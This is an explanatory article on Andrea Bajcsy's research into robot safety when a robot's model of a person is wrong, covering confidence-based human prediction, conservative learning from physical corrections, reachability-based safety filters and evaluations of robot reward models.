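# Andrea Bajcsy on robot safety and alignment when models of people are wrong

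## Bajcsy's claim that no model of a person is perfect

Andrea Bajcsy is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, where she leads the Interactive and Trustworthy Robotics Lab, or Intent Lab. She earned her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022 under Anca Dragan, who studies human-robot interaction, and Claire Tomlin, a control theorist. She studies the safety of robots that work near people and learn from them, especially what a robot should do when its expectations about a person are wrong. Kohlhaas (2026), in *Bajcsy Awarded Packard Fellowship for Science and Engineering*, places her work at the intersection of robotics, machine learning and AI safety.

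### Why a robot needs a model of a person

A robot that shares a room with someone has to plan around where that person will be in a few seconds. It could do this without a model of the person by avoiding every spot she could physically reach, but that approach is usually useless, though safe. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) worked with a small quadcopter and a person walking at about a metre a second in a space 3.66 metres square. She can get from the middle of the floor to any corner in under three seconds, so a quadcopter that avoids everywhere she could be soon has nowhere to fly.

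Robots therefore rely on a human model, a mathematical description of what a person wants or will do next. In her dissertation, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Bajcsy sorts these models into four families. Robust models account for everything a person could do, or for the worst thing they could do. Physics-based models make simple assumptions, such as that a pedestrian will keep the same speed and direction. Pattern-based models, which self-driving car companies favour, are neural networks or similar functions fitted to recordings of past behaviour. Planning-based models treat the person as pursuing an objective. Bajcsy works mostly with robust and planning-based models, though she thinks the problem she describes affects all four families.

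An objective is a function that scores how good a behaviour is. Engineers write it as a reward to maximise or a cost to minimise. For a person walking to a doorway, it might be the remaining distance. For a robot arm carrying a cup, it is typically a sum of features, such as height above the table and distance from a laptop, weighted by how much each matters to the person. The robot does not know the doorway or the weights, so it has to infer them from what the person does.

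A robot can only choose among the objectives or intentions that its designer has supplied. This set is called its hypothesis space, and it can be very small. One of the dissertation's robot arm experiments uses three features, each with a raw weight of 0, ½ or 1, which leaves nineteen distinct objectives after rescaling. If the person wants something that is not among the nineteen, the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent what the person wants.

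### The noisily rational model

An objective alone does not predict anyone, because people rarely do the best thing exactly. The usual remedy is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

An action's value includes both its immediate reward and what the person can still do afterwards. In the quadcopter work, it is the negative of the sum of the distance covered in this step and the distance then left to the goal. The model's form has roots in econometrics and mathematical psychology, and Bajcsy notes that it is a special case of Luce's choice rule.

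The exponential can be derived from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose an observer has watched some walks and knows the average of each feature f along them. Many probability distributions over walks would reproduce those averages. The principle picks the most uncertain one, which assumes the least beyond the data. Maximising −∫P log P, subject to matching the averages and to the probabilities summing to one, gives log P(walk) = λ·f(walk) + a constant, so P is proportional to exp(λ·f). The numbers λ act as the weights in the person's objective. If the weight vector is instead scaled to length one, β is the length of λ. The direction of λ then represents what the person cares about, and β represents how closely she seems to pursue it.

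At β = 0, the modelled person picks among her options at random, and as β grows she picks the best one more consistently. Much of the literature calls β the rationality coefficient and fixes it in advance. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who swerves around a coffee spill that the quadcopter cannot detect. Under the robot's model, her path is a poor way to reach her goal, but the fault is in the model, which leaves out the spill, and not in her judgement. They therefore call β model confidence, meaning how closely the robot should expect the person to follow its model, and have the robot estimate it continually from her movements.

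Calling β trust in the model instead of the person's rationality does not change the equation, but it gives a designer good reason to have the robot update β every fraction of a second. There would be little reason to revise an estimate of someone's rationality that often. Only changes in β are informative, because doubling every value and halving β gives the same predictions.

In an invented example, a pedestrian can go forward, sidestep or turn back, and the robot's model gives these actions the values 0, −1 and −2. The robot assigns a 90% probability to β = 5 (the model fits her well) and 10% to β = 0.1 (the model hardly fits her at all). Then she sidesteps once.

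| Action | Value | Probability if β = 5 | Probability if β = 0.1 | Robot's prediction before the sidestep | Robot's prediction after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 93.1% | 46.3% |
| Sidestep | −1 | 0.7% | 33.2% | 3.9% | 28.2% |
| Turn back | −2 | under 0.01% | 30.1% | 3.0% | 25.4% |

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability that setting gave the sidestep. This is 10% of 33.2%, or about 3.3%, for the low-confidence setting and 90% of 0.7%, or about 0.6%, for the high-confidence setting. The probability of the low-confidence setting therefore rises from 10% to about 85%, and the predicted chance of another sidestep rises from about 4% to 28%. A robot with β fixed at 5 would still assign the next sidestep a probability of 0.7%, however many it had already seen.

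Confidence also falls faster than it returns. The sidestep was about fifty times as likely under the low setting, but a step forward is only 2.7 times as likely under the high one, so the pedestrian must take about four steps forward to cancel one sidestep. This asymmetry is good for safety. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β and let the belief drift back towards an even spread between observations, so that old surprises count for less over time. The dissertation, four years later, uses only five values.

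### Four claims

Bajcsy starts from the claim that every model of a person can fail. "No model is ever perfect", she writes in the introduction to her dissertation, because a person can always move in a way that the model did not predict or to which it assigned too little probability. Behaviour varies between people, between places and over time, so a robot will encounter behaviour that its designers and training data did not cover. Her examples are a pedestrian playing soccer at the side of a San Francisco street and someone who deliberately blocks traffic. Her claim that models can fail is weaker than the claim that they are always wrong. Fisac and colleagues allow that a model may represent one person perfectly but miss a feature that explains the next person's behaviour. If models always failed, a designer could set β low and leave it there.

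Models of people fail only some of the time, so the robot should check its model against what the person does. According to the dissertation, the robot's confidence in its next predictions should depend on how accurately the model is predicting now. Bajcsy's 2021 research statement, also titled *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, calls machines that can do this "introspective robots". Bajcsy first applied this idea to models of pedestrians, and still wants robots to judge their own confidence in *What Does Safety Mean for Generalist Robots?* (2026), where a robot arm should recognize when it is not confident about a task that someone has requested.

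When the check fails, the robot should learn less. Bajcsy's earlier faculty profile lists "assistive robots that only learn from human feedback they can understand" as one of her goals. The worry behind this goal came from experience with a robot arm that kept misreading corrections, learned to carry coffee mugs at an angle, and spilled the coffee. Learning less protects the robot's objective from damage, but the person still does not get what she was asking for.

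The robot should also act more cautiously when its model fails. The same profile mentions autonomous vehicles that slow down around erratic pedestrians. In the quadcopter work, low confidence in the model makes the prediction of the person's position spread over more of the floor. The planner has to keep the chance of a collision under a set limit, so it leaves the person more room without needing a separate rule for caution.

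The claim that models can fail is the hardest of the four to dispute, but the least useful on its own. Its practical value depends on whether a robot can detect a failure in time, and on whether it should then learn less and act more cautiously.

### Which hypothesis is right, and whether any is

Many robot learning methods already account for uncertainty by keeping a full probability distribution over a person's possible objectives and using all of it to plan. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues object that such methods treat whatever a person does as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without allowing for the possibility that none is correct.

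This matters because of how Bayes' rule works. Suppose a robot knows two objectives, A and B, and thinks they are equally likely. A person gives it a push that had one chance in a thousand under A and one in ten thousand under B. The probabilities must sum to one, so the robot ends up 91% sure of A, even though the push was very unlikely under A too. More data of the same kind will make it surer, and its final belief will not show that both objectives explained the push poorly.

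Bobu and colleagues restore that record by having the robot infer β, which they call situational confidence in this setting, together with the objective. If some objective explains the push well, the robot's belief concentrates on that objective and a high β. If none does, its belief concentrates on low values of β whatever the objective, which is a usable sign that the whole space of objectives is at fault.

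Bobu and colleagues consider the alternatives of giving the robot a richer set of hypotheses or letting the set grow as data come in. They argue that even a complex model is not guaranteed to cover everything, and that a robot which keeps rebuilding its hypothesis space risks overfitting to the last thing the person did. They concede that a richer set also makes misspecification harder to detect. Some wrong objective will usually fit a single push fairly well, and the robot will then attribute the remaining mismatch to slight clumsiness by the person. Only plentiful and varied input can expose the error. The dissertation adds that one cannot tell from a low β whether the list of objectives or the noisily rational model itself is at fault.

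A robot that infers β is still limited to its hypotheses. Inferring β adds one more, roughly "this person does anything with equal probability", which can also be wrong. For example, someone striding towards a door that the robot does not know about is moving very predictably, but the low-β forecast spreads out in all directions around her. That forecast is safer than a confident error, but it still describes her movement poorly.

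### Learning as a dynamical system

The dissertation's most general idea comes from control theory. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time by a fixed rule in response to inputs. For a quadcopter, the state is position and velocity, and the inputs are thrust and tilt. Bajcsy proposes describing a robot's learning algorithm the same way, with the robot's current estimate as the state and the person's behaviour as the input. In the pedestrian example, the state is the robot's belief in the low-confidence setting, which starts at 10%. The input "sidestep" raises it to 85%, while "forward" would have lowered it to 4%.

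*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021), which Bajcsy wrote with Anand Siththaranjan, Tomlin and Dragan, works this out. It joins the person's physical state x and the robot's estimate θ̂ into a single state, and each human action u updates both halves:

next x = f_H(x, u), and next θ̂ = f_L(θ̂, x, u)

Here f_H describes how people move, and f_L is one step of the learning algorithm, such as one application of Bayes' rule. Control theorists call u a control input, although the robot does not control the person. Treating u this way lets researchers use existing tools to compute which states a system can reach and how soon.

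Designers can use those tools to answer questions about learning that they had mostly left to guesswork. They define which estimates count as having learned the truth, then solve backwards in time for the first moment at which the system can reach one of them. This gives the best-case time to learn if the person acts to help the learner, and the worst-case time if she acts to mislead it. A car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic could keep to a plan that is safe whether the other driver turns or goes straight, and commit only after the worst-case time has passed.

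The worst case depends heavily on which actions the analyst allows the person. If any action is allowed, the other driver may abandon her real intention to confuse the car, and the bound becomes very pessimistic. The paper's more realistic option allows only actions that have at least a minimum probability under the human model. This gives shorter times, but the bound then holds only if people stick to actions that are likely under the model, and Bajcsy says robots should doubt that assumption.

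The same method can measure how quickly a robot could detect that its model has failed. In a bookstore layout where the robot knew of one goal, the shortest possible time to conclude that a person was not following the model ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where she started. These times assume she behaves in the way that reveals the mismatch fastest. Even then, at a metre a second, she would cover about one to three metres before the robot could detect it.

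## Learning what a person wants from corrections the robot may not understand

Unlike most pedestrians who surprise a robot, someone who takes hold of a robot arm and pushes it is usually trying to tell the robot something. The robot needs a rule for how much to learn from the push.

The oldest way for a robot to respond to a correction is to learn nothing from it. Under impedance control, which Bajcsy calls the most prevalent approach in physical human-robot interaction, the arm behaves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the path when they let go. This has advantages, because the arm yields to touch, needs no human model that could be wrong, and keeps its objective even if someone bumps into it. According to an article on Robohub, a robotics news site, this is the right response if the robot's original objective was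 correct, since any contact is then simply a disturbance. If the objective was wrong, though, the person has to keep pushing for as long as the task lasts.

Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan began from the opposite assumption in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2017). People push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about the objective. The robot first guesses which path the person would have liked, by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push while keeping the two ends fixed. Then it compares the features of the two paths:

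new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The constant α sets how fast the robot learns. The robot replans with the new weights and keeps them after the person lets go. Because it has learned an objective and not just a path, a person who pushes it closer to one table should not have to push it again at the next.

This rule approximates an exact solution, which would keep a probability for every possible objective and plan around what future pushes might reveal. Computing the exact solution takes too long while someone is holding the arm. In simulations, the approximation did almost as well as a more complete solution. In a user study with a seven-jointed arm, people spent less time and effort on corrections with this rule than with impedance control. Learning from a push is better than springing back when the push concerns something the robot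 can represent.

But people are imprecise, and someone pressing the arm down may also tilt the cup. In 2018 the same four researchers tried updating only the feature the person most likely meant to change. When two weights were wrong, this brought the robot closer to the right objective. When only the weight on table distance was wrong, it left the robot further from the right distance than updating every feature did, although it preserved the cup's angle. Participants said they had less to undo. Both versions assumed that the robot's list already included every relevant feature.

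### The coffee mugs

That assumption failed in the incident with the tilted coffee mugs, which happened during a household cleaning task. Bajcsy draws two lessons from it in the conclusion of her dissertation: a robot can learn the wrong thing when a person tries to teach it about an aspect of the task it does not know, and avoiding collisions is too narrow a notion of safety.

This is an anecdote, but the update rule explains how it could happen. The rule can only change the weights of features the robot already has. If the value of any of those features changes during a push, the rule changes that feature's weight, whatever the push was for. Further pushes of the same kind make the error worse.

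Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) presented a test case for this problem in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. A person pushes the robot's arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table. They proposed that robots "learn conservatively", learning from a push only to the extent that it makes sense as an attempt to change something in the robot's model. Their 2020 paper extended the idea to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task.

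### Scaling the update to the push

The 2020 method writes the objective as a cost and bends the planned path as before. It then estimates β, the robot's situational confidence, from how efficiently the person pushed. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares that with the actual push:

estimated β = k ÷ (2λ × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

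Here k is the number of independent directions in which a person can push, and λ is how much the model assumes people dislike effort. The formula comes from the noisily rational model, which makes the probability of a push proportional to β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ × wasted effort), where wasted effort is the difference between the two squares. The estimate is the β that maximizes this probability. Suppose the robot tests whether a person wants the cup lower. A push straight down wastes little effort toward that aim, so β is high, while a mostly sideways push gives a low β and means she probably wanted something else.

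The robot still needs a way to judge when β is too low. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a particular feature, then computed β for each push with and without that feature on the robot's list. The values were close to zero when the feature was missing and higher on average when it was included (p = 0.0017), though the higher values varied widely because some people pushed more skilfully than others. The robot can use these two sets of values to convert any new β into a probability that some objective in its hypothesis space explains the push well.

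The last step scales the update:

new weights = old weights − α × s × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The minus sign appears because the objective is now a cost. The factor s, between 0 and 1, combines the probability that the push is well explained with how likely the observed change in features would be if the push were well explained and if it were not. At s = 1 the update is the 2017 rule, and at s = 0 the robot learns nothing.

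In an invented example, a robot knows only table distance and cup angle. The push is a force in three directions, so k = 3, and λ and α are both set to 1. The person pushes the arm away from her body with 10 newtons, and her hand also presses down with 2, so the squared size of the push is 100 + 4 = 104. Pressing straight down with 2 newtons would have lowered the cup just as much, with a squared size of only 4. The wasted effort is therefore 100, and β for table distance is 3 ÷ 200, or 0.015. The push also tilts the cup slightly, which a 1-newton nudge could have done, and the same calculation gives a β of about 0.015 for cup angle.

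Suppose values this low are 19 times as common among poorly explained pushes as among well explained ones. If the two kinds of push were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this push is well explained is 5%. If the change in features is equally likely for both kinds, s is also 5%.

| Feature | Change caused by the push | Weight before | Weight after a full update | Weight after a 5% update |
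|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from table | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Tilt of cup | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.495 |

After the full update, the robot stays close to the table and gives less weight to keeping the cup upright, though the person asked for neither change. The scaled update hardly changes anything. If she had pressed down with 2 newtons and slipped sideways by only half a newton, β would have been 6. If a β that high favoured a well explained push by 19 to 1, the table weight would have risen to 0.38, almost as high as after the full update.

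The table has no row for distance from her body because the robot has no weight for it. Once she lets go, the arm goes back to passing close to her, and she will probably push again. If the robot judges each push separately, ten pushes like the first will raise the table weight to about 0.2, so scaling slows unintended learning but does not stop it.

### The user study

The 2020 paper reports a study with 12 participants aged 18 to 30, ten of them with technical backgrounds. The same study first appeared in the 2018 paper with the same statistics, so the two papers provide only one experiment on live learning. The two-by-two design varied whether the robot learned fully from every push or scaled its updates, and whether the feature that needed correcting was on the robot's list. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong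 angle. Participants saw the faulty path and the path they should teach, practised once, and then completed two recorded rounds with each method.

Bobu and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the features of the ideal path and those of the path the robot took. They also measured the length of the path the weights followed during learning, since a long one suggests that the robot kept learning things and unlearning them. Scaling gave lower regret (p = 0.001) and a shorter learning path (p = 0.0025) when corrections were poorly explained. They found no significant difference in regret (p = 0.9991) or learning path length (p = 0.1584) for well explained corrections.

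In the survey, participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled updates (p = 0.0046). The updates did not significantly change their ratings of whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). One would expect this from a method that reduces unintended learning but doesn't teach the robot anything new.

The evidence is good, but it supports only a narrow claim. Calibration and testing used the same few features, and each correction was clearly about either something on the robot's list or something missing from it. In a home, it will often be harder to tell which kind of correction a person is making.

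### Where detection fails

A missing feature can change together with a known one. In the demonstration experiments, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping a cup of coffee away from their bodies, something the robot had no feature for. When the person started in one position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every objective. When the person started in another, some of the routes also happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, and it became highly confident that those people wanted to protect the laptop. A robot that learned this would keep away from the person only as long as the laptop stayed where it was.

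A longer list of features makes such coincidences more common. As a rough illustration, suppose that each feature has one line along which a push changes it most efficiently, that these lines point in random directions in three dimensions, and that any push within 15 degrees of a line looks efficient. A push about something else then has a 3.4% chance of matching any given feature. The chance that it matches at least one is about 7% with two features and 82% with fifty. Only the person can supply the varied pushes that would expose the false matches.

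The method can also raise a false alarm when the relevant feature is already on the robot's list. One listed feature was the cup's distance from the table. To show the robot that the cup should stay close to the table, people lowered it gradually. But the robot's cost added up that distance along the whole path, so the best path was to drop straight to the tabletop and skim along it. People's natural movements therefore looked like noise, and a single demonstration did not clearly identify the objective, though all 12 together did. If the feature had been missing, the list would have had to change.

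For pushes, the estimate of β also depends on people saving effort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three key assumptions of earlier work on corrections: people correct a robot only when its objective is substantially wrong, they can tell accurately when a correction is necessary, and they trade off precision against physical effort. Someone in a hurry who shoves the arm in roughly the right direction could easily look like someone asking for something the robot does not know.

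Even if a robot could always detect when it doesn't understand a correction, it would still pass too close to the person. Bobu and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model, but one correction is very little data for choosing among everything that could be missing. In 2020 they suggested, but did not test experimentally, that a robot with low confidence in every objective could stop and ask, or switch to a richer hypothesis space.

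*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) gets more information from each correction than earlier work did, by using when a person steps in as well as what she does next. The method turns each correction into comparisons that rank the corrected path above the one it replaced and treat the robot's behaviour as getting worse just before the person intervened. From 876 corrections by 120 people, it learns a nonlinear function rather than a weighted sum. Comparisons from after the intervention were best for inferring the person's goal, while those from before it were good for forecasting corrections. Using both worked well on both tasks, even for people who were not in the training data. The function still takes a designer's features as input, so although it can combine them in new ways, it cannot add one that the designer left out.

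A person could perhaps correct a robot more directly by telling it what it missed. The CMU Intent Lab has a 2025 paper on updating a robot's safety representations from natural language feedback.

### Do larger learned models remove the problem?

A designer could also let the robot learn features from camera images instead of listing them. Bajcsy was interested in this in 2022, but warned that a learned representation can have gaps too. It might capture where a person's hand is during a handover but miss which way their body is facing.

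By 2026 roboticists had reward models that score a robot's behaviour frame by frame from a video and a written instruction. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three of them in *Position*, a paper calling for more data on bad robot behaviour. ReWind learns from successful demonstrations and from artificial failures made by altering those demonstrations. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5 from August 2025, to reason about the frames and score them. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict rewards.

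The test used real robot runs from RoboArena, a benchmark in which human evaluators score each attempt from 0 to 100. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, Tian and colleagues checked whether the reward model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluators. The three models' rankings matched the human ones on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. The match rate fell to the low or middle 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for tool use, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mismatches may be near ties, since the test included pairs whose human scores differed by any amount.

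In one of the team's own videos, the instruction was to put a lid on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another video, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising. These models don't use a list of features that could be incomplete, but their errors are much like the arm's failure to distinguish protecting a person from protecting a laptop. Visible progress usually accompanies success in their training data, so they reward progress even when the robot is doing the job badly.

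Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions made little or no difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, such as picking and placing, where errors were easy to see. On tool use and pouring, videos were not enough, but adding frame-by-frame scores for the bad behaviour brought a gain of about 10%. GVL generated those scores itself, and the researchers kept the ones that agreed with human preferences. The failure descriptions came from the same tasks as the test, so the results show that a model can use feedback about familiar kinds of failure, but not whether it would then recognise unfamiliar ones. Newer vision-language models may also start from a higher baseline than GPT-5.

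The paper answers several objections. One is that models trained on the web have already seen plenty of accidents. Tian and colleagues reply that such footage does not show which robot behaviours people would mark down. Another is that the models lack touch, force and sound. This is a real limitation, but it cannot fully explain the excessive rewards, because people can judge these runs without touch or force data. A third is a proposal to write formal rules that a computer can check. Tian and colleagues think such rules could complement learned rewards, but the rules have been hard to scale to open-ended settings, and somebody would again have to think of everything that matters.

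The remaining objection, and the one closest to Bajcsy's earlier work, is that the reward model should estimate its own uncertainty, so that researchers need not collect failures. Tian and colleagues answer that a model given only examples of good behaviour has almost no way to learn how often it wrongly rates bad behaviour as good. Likewise, the 2020 method could recognise a poorly explained push only because researchers had first collected pushes that they knew the robot could not explain.

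## Staying safe around people who do not behave as predicted

A robot arm that cannot interpret a push can limit the damage by learning less from it. A robot moving among people has a harder problem, because it may hit someone before it detects that its prediction was wrong.

The robot could trust the prediction anyway and take short, direct paths, but these may be unsafe if someone does something the model doesn't cover. It could instead stay out of the person's forward reachable set, which is everywhere she could physically get to within a given time, but the quadcopter from the first section would soon have nowhere to fly.

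A less drastic worst-case method accounts for the robot's ability to dodge. It computes a backward reachable tube, which is the set of all states from which the robot cannot guarantee avoiding a collision if the other party acts in the worst possible way. The robot only has to stay outside the tube. Bajcsy considers even this too pessimistic for most encounters with people. It makes sense for an aircraft to prepare for the worst possible wind, but people seldom try to crash into robots. However, any milder assumption about people may be false.

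Between 2018 and 2022, Bajcsy and her co-authors developed several methods that take a middle course by making the robot's caution depend on its model of the person.

### Predictions that spread out

In the quadcopter work by Fisac and colleagues (2018), extended in a 2019 journal paper, the planner leaves a person more room as model confidence β falls. It applies its collision threshold (1% in the published examples) to each point on a path separately, which can underestimate the danger of the whole path. A path with ten points at 0.9% each would pass, though the chance of a collision somewhere along it could be as high as 9%.

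To test the method, the researchers recorded 16 people walking in three settings, then flew a simulated quadcopter through replays of the 48 walks. One version of the quadcopter inferred β, and the other two kept it fixed at 0.05 (low confidence) or 10 (high confidence). When people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the version that inferred β generally kept further away from them than either fixed version and reached its own goal sooner. When people walked to a goal that was missing from the model, the distances were similar, but inferring β saved several seconds.

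Constant caution was therefore not the safest policy around the spill. In a related flight demonstration, low fixed confidence made the quadcopter swerve suddenly and much too far. The results are encouraging, but the recorded walkers in the replays could not react to the drone as people could in a real encounter.

A 2019 extension handled several people by predicting each one's movement separately. It did not model how people step around each other, and relied on falling confidence in its predictions to compensate. In a simulation with ten pedestrians in a 25-by-20-metre area, all five robots reached their goals.

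Even at low confidence, the robot's predictions don't give worst-case protection, because the noisily rational model draws each action independently. Suppose a person walks at a metre a second, and in the model she chooses a new random heading every quarter of a second. After two seconds, the model gives her less than a 1% chance of being more than 1.5 metres from where she started, since most of her steps cancel out. A real person walking steadily towards a door the robot doesn't know about would be two metres away. As Bajcsy points out, the prediction covers the full forward reachable set only as the collision threshold approaches zero. Frequent replanning helps, because the robot can correct its forecast before the person has gone far.

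### Ruling out only very unlikely actions

In 2020, Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues proposed relying less on the model of human behavior, using it only to discard actions whose probability falls below a threshold. Their method treats the rest as equally possible and computes everywhere the person could end up. The prediction therefore still covers someone who keeps walking in an unexpected direction, as long as no step's probability falls below the threshold.

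The calculation also has to track how the robot's belief would change along each path. If the person's first step is towards one goal, the robot would give that goal a higher probability, which changes the actions it should allow for next. Without this, the model would treat her as choosing a new goal at every step.

In simulations of people who moved more or less directly towards a known goal, the predicted region filled about 45% of the full forward reachable set, about twice as much as an ordinary Bayesian prediction did. The researchers also simulated seven walks to unlisted goals and seven around unknown obstacles. The larger region contained the person's real path more reliably as her behaviour departed further from the model.

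They then tried the methods on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, while a person walked to a point midway between the two goals in the robot's model of her. With the full forward reachable set, the robot had to leave the test area to avoid her. With the Bayesian prediction, it collided with her. With the new method, it corrected its course early and reached its goal.

The threshold creates a new risk, because the prediction leaves out any action that the model wrongly puts below it. In the earlier worked example, the predicted chance of the pedestrian sidestepping was 0.7% when β was fixed at 5, so a 2% threshold would have removed the sidestep. When the robot was unsure about β, the chance was 3.9%, so the same threshold would have kept it. The 2020 work left combining thresholds with model confidence for later.

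### A driving model that can revert to the worst case

Tian, Sun, Bajcsy and colleagues combined the two in a 2022 method that forms a chapter of Bajcsy's dissertation. They built a safety filter, which lets a system pursue its task and overrides it only when an action would make a later failure unavoidable. Their filter takes control when the car reaches the edge of the backward reachable tube.

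The human model treats a merge as a game in which the other driver either leads or follows, and the robot infers her role together with β. The robot drops trajectories with a probability below 0.001, finds the range of acceleration and steering in the rest, and uses the tube that guards against that range. If the other driver seems to be making room, the range narrows and the tube shrinks. If neither role explains her driving, β falls, the trajectories become about equally likely, and the full tube returns. For the full tube to return, the threshold must be low enough to keep every trajectory when all are equally likely, so at 0.001 the robot must be considering fewer than a thousand of them.

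The researchers simulated drivers who followed the model, followed it noisily, or held their controls constant as a distracted driver might. There were no collisions when the robot used either tube. The override rate in the table is how often the filter took control, and the reward gain is how much the adaptive tube improved the robot's driving score.

| Setting | Other driver | Override rate, full tube | Override rate, adaptive tube | Reward gain |
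|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway | Follows the model | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Highway | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

The team also tested the method in the roundabout with one part removed at a time. Without the confidence estimate β, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. When the robot kept β but used a model in which drivers ignore it, it never collided with a cooperative driver, but the override rate was 24.7, about the same as with the full tube. The interaction model therefore made the robot more efficient, and β kept it safe when that model was wrong.

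The collision figures offer limited reassurance because each row averages only 20 interactions. If the true collision rate were 14%, 20 interactions would still pass without a collision about one time in twenty. Constant controls are also a fairly gentle form of unmodelled driving. A driver who makes room and then suddenly accelerates would be a harder test.

The researchers also replayed 200 pairs of cars from recorded traffic. The adaptive tube was smaller than the full one and flagged fewer interactions as unsafe, but human drivers still entered states it would have forbidden.

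### Does the robot find out in time?

The main objection to these methods is that confidence falls only after the person has done something surprising. While the driving filter is using a small tube, the car may enter states that lie inside the full tube. If the other driver then stops cooperating, the filter restores the full tube, but the car is already inside it. The car can still brake or swerve, and will often avoid a collision, but the filter can no longer guarantee that it will.

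In the 2021 bookstore analysis described in the first section, the shortest possible detection delay was 0.9 to 2.72 seconds. This is the time the robot needed to go from an even belief between β = 0 and β = 1 to 90% belief that β was 0. It observed the pedestrian every 0.45 seconds, so detection took two to six observations.

The robot could easily detect that its model was wrong when the person was in open space near the door it assumed was her goal, because she could walk directly away from the door. Detection was harder in a cramped corner, where every available move might have been part of a route to the door. A robot that started with more confidence in its model also took longer to lower that confidence.

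These figures are lower bounds. A robot with the same model, learning rule and observation rate could not reach 90% belief any sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to get there by any particular time, because someone with an unknown goal may move just as the model expects for a long while. Bajcsy concludes that robots should replan faster than the best-case detection time and take more care in cramped places. A designer could go further and have the robot guard against every possible movement for at least that long, though this would bring back some of the worst-case caution the method was meant to avoid.

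A worst-case time is more useful, but it requires a complete list of intentions. For the left-turn example in the first section, the researchers simulated three planners. One guarded against both of the other driver's possible moves throughout, one committed to a single prediction after about a third of a second, and one waited for the computed worst-case time before committing. When both moves were given equal probability at the start, the planner that committed early collided. The one that waited kept an average gap of 0.55 metres at the closest point and finished 3.42 metres from its goal, compared with 6.88 metres for the planner that never committed.

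The gap varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.77 metres, so the average doesn't show that every run was safe. The worst-case time also assumed that the other driver took only actions with a probability of at least 27% under the model. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues developed this kind of planning further in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2024).

### Assuming only that people will brake

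A robot would not need to detect a failing model if it assumed very little about people. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) assume that people avoid an accident when they can, and take one of a set of backup actions when they are not sure they can. For a driver, this set might include any steering combined with at least a certain amount of braking. They also assume that people allow for the robot's own backup action, such as braking gradually to a stop.

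A shield runs on top of the robot's existing controller. Before letting the controller act, the shield computes a region containing every state that could follow if both parties keep to these assumptions. If the whole region is safe, the controller proceeds. Otherwise, the robot uses its backup action. In simulations with artificial drivers and with real people at a keyboard, the shield prevented accidents even when the underlying controller ignored people completely.

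Inala and colleagues call this property "safety modulo fault" because it excludes cases where the person does not act as assumed. The shield has no belief to update, so it has no detection delay. But its guarantee does not cover a distracted driver who fails to brake, and it cannot detect such a driver. The 2022 driving filter responds to her by returning to the full tube, though possibly too late. Shielding suits settings such as traffic, where designers can rely on a few evasive habits, better than settings such as kitchens, where it is harder to say what everyone would do to avoid a robot arm.

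### From models of people to models of the world

Bajcsy's recent work keeps the safety filter but applies it to a wider range of failures. In the 2025 talk *Towards Open World Robot Safety*, Bajcsy gives the examples of staying out of areas behind caution tape and pulling objects gently from clutter so that nothing falls. The models behind this work mainly predict what will happen in the world, such as to a stack of blocks when an arm pulls one out, rather than what a person will do.

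Such a filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, computed the unsafe states inside such a model. In a simple simulated driving task, their image-based controller kept the car safe in 240 of 250 trials, all starting from states in which safety was possible. A version given the car's exact position and heading did so in 246.

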